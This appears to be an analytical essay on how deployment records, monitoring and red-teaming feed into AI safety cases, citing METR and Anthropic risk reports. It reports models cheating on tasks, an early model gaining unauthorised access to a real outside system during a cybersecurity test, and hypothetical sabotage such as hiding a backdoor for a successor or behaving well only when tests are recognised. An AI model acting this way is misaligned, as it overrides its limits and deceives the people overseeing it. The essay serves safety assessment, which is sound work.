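One question is whether the model could do far more than Anthropic thought. METR had found little convincing evidence on this in the report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In the end, none of them believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

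Public use can partly fill this gap. When a developer releases a new model, many people test what it can do, and anyone who gets it to do something astonishing has good reason to publish the result. This is a targeted search for capabilities, and its successes are easy to notice. The search works less well for skills that people want to hide, such as planning a crime, and for work that takes longer than the model has been available.

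The record can also help show whether the model often misbehaves in ordinary use. A model that has a billion conversations a year has about 77 million in four weeks. If it did something seriously harmful in one conversation in 100,000, there would be about 770 cases. Even if people noticed and reported only one case in 100, the developer would expect about eight reports, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 2,200. A few weeks without a report are therefore enough to make frequent, serious misbehaviour very unlikely.

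A few weeks of ordinary use without an incident reveal almost nothing about sabotage. Anthropic's report covers eight ways it could happen, including poisoning the training data of future models and interfering with decisions inside major governments. A conversation about a recipe gives the model no opportunity to do any of these. Some would also take much longer than a few weeks to have a visible effect, so if a model had hidden a backdoor for its successor in February, we shouldn't expect a public incident by March.

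METR listed misbehaviour that a count of major incidents would miss. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. In another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR thought this made it plausible that Anthropic's tests had missed similar or worse behaviour. It also expected that the model could recognise many of those tests as artificial.

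One of Anthropic's tests measured almost exactly the failure that a short deployment record would miss. The model had to misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but often enough that it would happen at least once in a large deployment. Opus 4.6 did badly, but that isn't reassuring. According to the passage METR quotes, Anthropic doubted that the test had drawn out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the results.

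Anthropic (2026) discovered in August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test. METR's statement remains true, because it referred to public deployment. But the record of the model's development already contained this incident when METR completed its review in March, and neither organisation knew about it. Knowing might not have changed METR's conclusion, since nothing suggests sabotage, but the incident would have belonged on METR's list of misbehaviour and been more serious than most of the entries.

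METR gave the record about the right weight. The few weeks without incident added confidence to a conclusion that rested mainly on other evidence, but they were not enough to settle METR's doubts about the alignment tests.

### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. The new model was much more capable and worked more independently. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were dangerous at that level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

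On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of the main text's "very low". Five weeks later, the company disclosed the first three break-ins from its cybersecurity tests, and in its August risk report it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic has since said the change reflects greater uncertainty after those disclosures.

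The company didn't think its earlier reasoning had failed. The Next Web quotes its view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Raising the rating anyway looks inconsistent, but it can be correct. For the regulator who allowed a 1% chance of a mistake in the safety argument, a surprise that raised this doubt to 5% would make the worst-case risk five times higher, although every argument would read exactly as before. (These numbers are only an illustration. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its staff couldn't agree on a precise probability.)

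Several arguments in the August report depend on Anthropic noticing bad behaviour. In Zvi's summary, the first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to misbehave without Anthropic's oversight detecting it. Anthropic grants that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The models in the cybersecurity tests weren't especially covert, yet the company took months to notice what some of them had done. It missed failures that nobody tried to hide, which was good reason for more doubt about every argument that assumes it would have seen a problem.

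However, the models in those tests were mostly trying to complete a task, with safeguards switched off, which differs from sabotage by a model with a hidden aim. When a deliberate search finds a failure, Anthropic suggests asking whether a similar situation could arise in real deployment and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. For these incidents, the answer to the first question is partly yes, since customers also give models hard tasks and internet access. The second is unusually easy to answer because the systems the models broke into were real.

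The Next Web reports that Claude, which Anthropic asked to review the draft, described the decision about the overall risk rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Zvi thinks "very low" would have been misleading and leans towards "medium". He also points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately planted misalignment as low, so the overall risk could hardly be very low. These terms have no strict definitions, so much of the disagreement may be about vocabulary, and a reader learns more from the reasons for the change than from the rating itself.

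The rating rose while monitoring was improving. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%. By August, according to Zvi's summary, one monitor covered all the visible reasoning from the most common agent software for most staff, though other kinds of use still had very little coverage. A month with no recorded incidents in that software is therefore better evidence after August than before March.

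### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI has long argued for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that no amount of laboratory testing could predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that progress towards very capable AI looks more like a continuous series of systems than one sudden jump, so lessons from one system help make the next one safer.

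This is a strong argument for claim 1, that failures are rare in the same kind of use, because ordinary users find the common failures quickly and the developer can fix them. It also helps with claim 3, about people who search for failures, because real attackers try things that testers didn't think of. But the developer can learn from an attack and repair the system only if it notices the attack. It learns much less from a year in which it notices none.

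Iterative deployment supports claim 2, about growth, when the developer expands use in steps and checks the results of each step before taking the next, as in confidence bootstrapping. A launch to hundreds of millions of people in one week doesn't provide that support, even if the developer calls it iterative.

For claim 4, that the model will not seek out a failure, the argument depends on models becoming willing to misbehave before they become good at hiding it. If they do, a clumsy attempt by an early model will warn everyone about the later ones. Deployment also helps show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, which tests alone can't settle. A model that was faking would have to keep it up through a great many real tasks that no tester designed. This is a good reason to count records from high-stakes work, provided some of that work gave the model something to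 gain by misbehaving. The record offers little protection against a model that becomes skilled at hiding before it has a reason to act.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will spread slowly through the areas where mistakes do the most harm, because organisations and regulators there demand evidence first. It argues that a system will have to work reliably in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense will fail in those settings.

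This supports claims 1 and 2, since each step extends a record to slightly more demanding use. Records rarely support claim 3, and Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly don't rely on the model's record for it. They want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, such as in email filters, because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's.

Their argument is weakest on claim 4. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem to work on during development and deployment, but a deceptive system could behave well in less critical settings, as King Lear's daughters did before he gave them power. The slow handover they expect also hasn't happened everywhere. AI developers, where most of the sabotage in Anthropic's reports would take place, have adopted the technology faster than almost anyone. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes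 a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production software. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company makes heavy use of an internal model that it doesn't plan to release, so that model will never build up a record of public use.

### Where the record fits in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early account of how to write one for advanced AI. The developer defines the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the unacceptable outcomes. It then breaks the system into parts and argues that neither the parts nor their interactions will lead to those outcomes. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, and a deployment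 record helps with each to a different degree.

An *inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause the catastrophe even if it tried. Public use helps check this, because it can expose abilities that the tests missed. Developers need that check more than they used to. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in its models' capabilities.

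A *control* argument is that safeguards would stop the harm even if the system attempted it. Near misses are better evidence for this than a count of zero incidents. The main evidence in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) comes from a red team that makes a model attack the safeguards in a test environment. Deployment becomes relevant when the developer has to show that the safeguards work at least as well in real use.

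A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system could cause the catastrophe but won't. People are most tempted to cite a clean record for this kind of argument, but this is usually where it helps least, for the reasons that apply to claim 4. The fourth kind, *deference*, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. Their past accuracy would be relevant, but an adviser with a hidden aim could give accurate advice for years and mislead people only on the question most important to that aim.

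For misuse, later work calls for updating the safety argument after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), also led by Clymer, starts with how much effort a red team needs to get past the safeguards. The developer uses this to model how many would-be attackers would give up, and updates the estimate as new attacks appear. In its 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic also accepted that their effectiveness could change, and planned to keep checking them through a bug bounty, threat intelligence and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

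An assessor can find out how much a safety case relies on the record by deleting every mention of deployment and reading what remains. METR's statement that it would have been "less confident" came from such an exercise. If what remains still supports the claim, the record is only supporting evidence and can be fairly rough. Otherwise, the record is needed to prove the claim, and the assessor should examine the record as strictly as any other proof.

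The wording of the claim matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments in which models turned against their employers, and it says the company was not aware of any such case in real deployments. That wording is right because the record wouldn't support the stronger claim that no such cases occur.

Outsiders also need enough information to judge whether anyone would have noticed a failure. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that developers publish what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each kind of deployment and what fraction of planted attacks reach a human reviewer. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but later filters can discard some flagged attacks before anyone reads them. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything its employees had flagged, which means little if employees flag only obvious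 cases.

### One row for each claim

The assessor should write down which claim the record is supposed to support, then fill in the row for that claim in the table before looking at the size of the record.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Unit of exposure | What would defeat it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failures are rare in the same kind of use | A count for the current version, the share of planted failures that monitors catch, and a comparison of past and future use | Independent conversations or tasks | More failures than the claim allows, a gap in monitoring, or a new kind of use | When the model, its tools or its users change, or when future use outgrows past use |
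| 2. Failures will stay rare when use grows | Elicitation probabilities for a fresh sample of real queries, and earlier forecasts that proved accurate | Distinct queries, each answered many times | The worst queries getting worse faster than forecast, or a new kind of query | At each large step in use, and whenever the mix of queries shifts |
| 3. People who search will not find a failure | Recent searches by skilled people and AI agents, with their methods, hours and costs, and proof that they can find planted triggers | Independent search campaigns | One working jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed, or a cheaper or different method of search | When the developer retrains the model or better search tools appear |
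| 4. The model will not seek one out | Realistic tests with blocked routes and chances to gain by misbehaving, evidence that the model doesn't recognise them, and study of its internal workings | Distinct real opportunities, and difficult runs in which the intended route is blocked | Serious misconduct in a realistic test, signs that the model spots tests, or altered logs | With each new model, and whenever the model gets wider access |

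The last column has no fixed dates because most of these claims expire when a particular event happens. Scheduled reviews are still useful as a backstop, and Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months, which is reasonable for a full review. But the company confirmed its "very low" rating in June and disclosed its cybersecurity incidents only five weeks later, so an assessor shouldn't wait for the next scheduled report when something in the fourth column happens.

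### The billion conversations, row by row

Suppose the developer from the running example shows an assessor its record of a billion clean conversations over one year. The current version of the model accounts for 100 million of them.

For claim 1, how much weight the record deserves depends on the failure. If the model deleted files without permission in one conversation in ten million, the current version would have done so about ten times. Users nearly always notice missing files, so if nobody has complained, the true rate is almost certainly lower. If somebody would notice only one in ten cases of dangerous help with a weapon, the upper bound on the rate of such help is about one in 3.3 million conversations, which would allow about 300 cases in the next billion. The assessor can accept the claim about files until the next version, but the claim about weapons needs other evidence.

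The total number of conversations doesn't settle claim 2. The developer's near misses and filter tests are a better starting point, and they gave an estimate of 0.04 failures a year. If use grows tenfold and the model, the filter and the mix of requests stay the same, that becomes 0.4 a year, or a 33% chance of at least one failure in a year. The developer needs a better filter before it grows that much, and the assessor should ask whether the new customers will send the same kinds of request.

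For claim 3, the 20 serious search campaigns in the record put an upper bound of 28% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, so the chance of at least one success in five new campaigns could be as high as 81%. Another billion ordinary conversations wouldn't change that bound. To lower it to 1%, the developer would need about 300 independent campaigns without a success, all of which it could observe. These would cost $900,000 at $3,000 each. A large developer can afford that, but it would struggle to find 300 teams that don't all try the same things.

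For claim 4, the assessor counts real opportunities. If there were none, a 1% belief that the model is unsafe stays at 1%. The 10,000 long runs with a blocked route are some evidence about a model that takes whatever route works, but they are still consistent with up to 300 catastrophes in a million such runs. The developer's record therefore doesn't justify giving the model wider access.

When a row is this weak, the developer can sometimes make a smaller claim instead of collecting more evidence, for instance by asking for approval for chat but not for long unsupervised tasks. It can also change the system so that less depends on the claim. If tests confirm that the surrounding software keeps the model from reaching its own weights, the assessor no longer has to decide whether the model would copy them.
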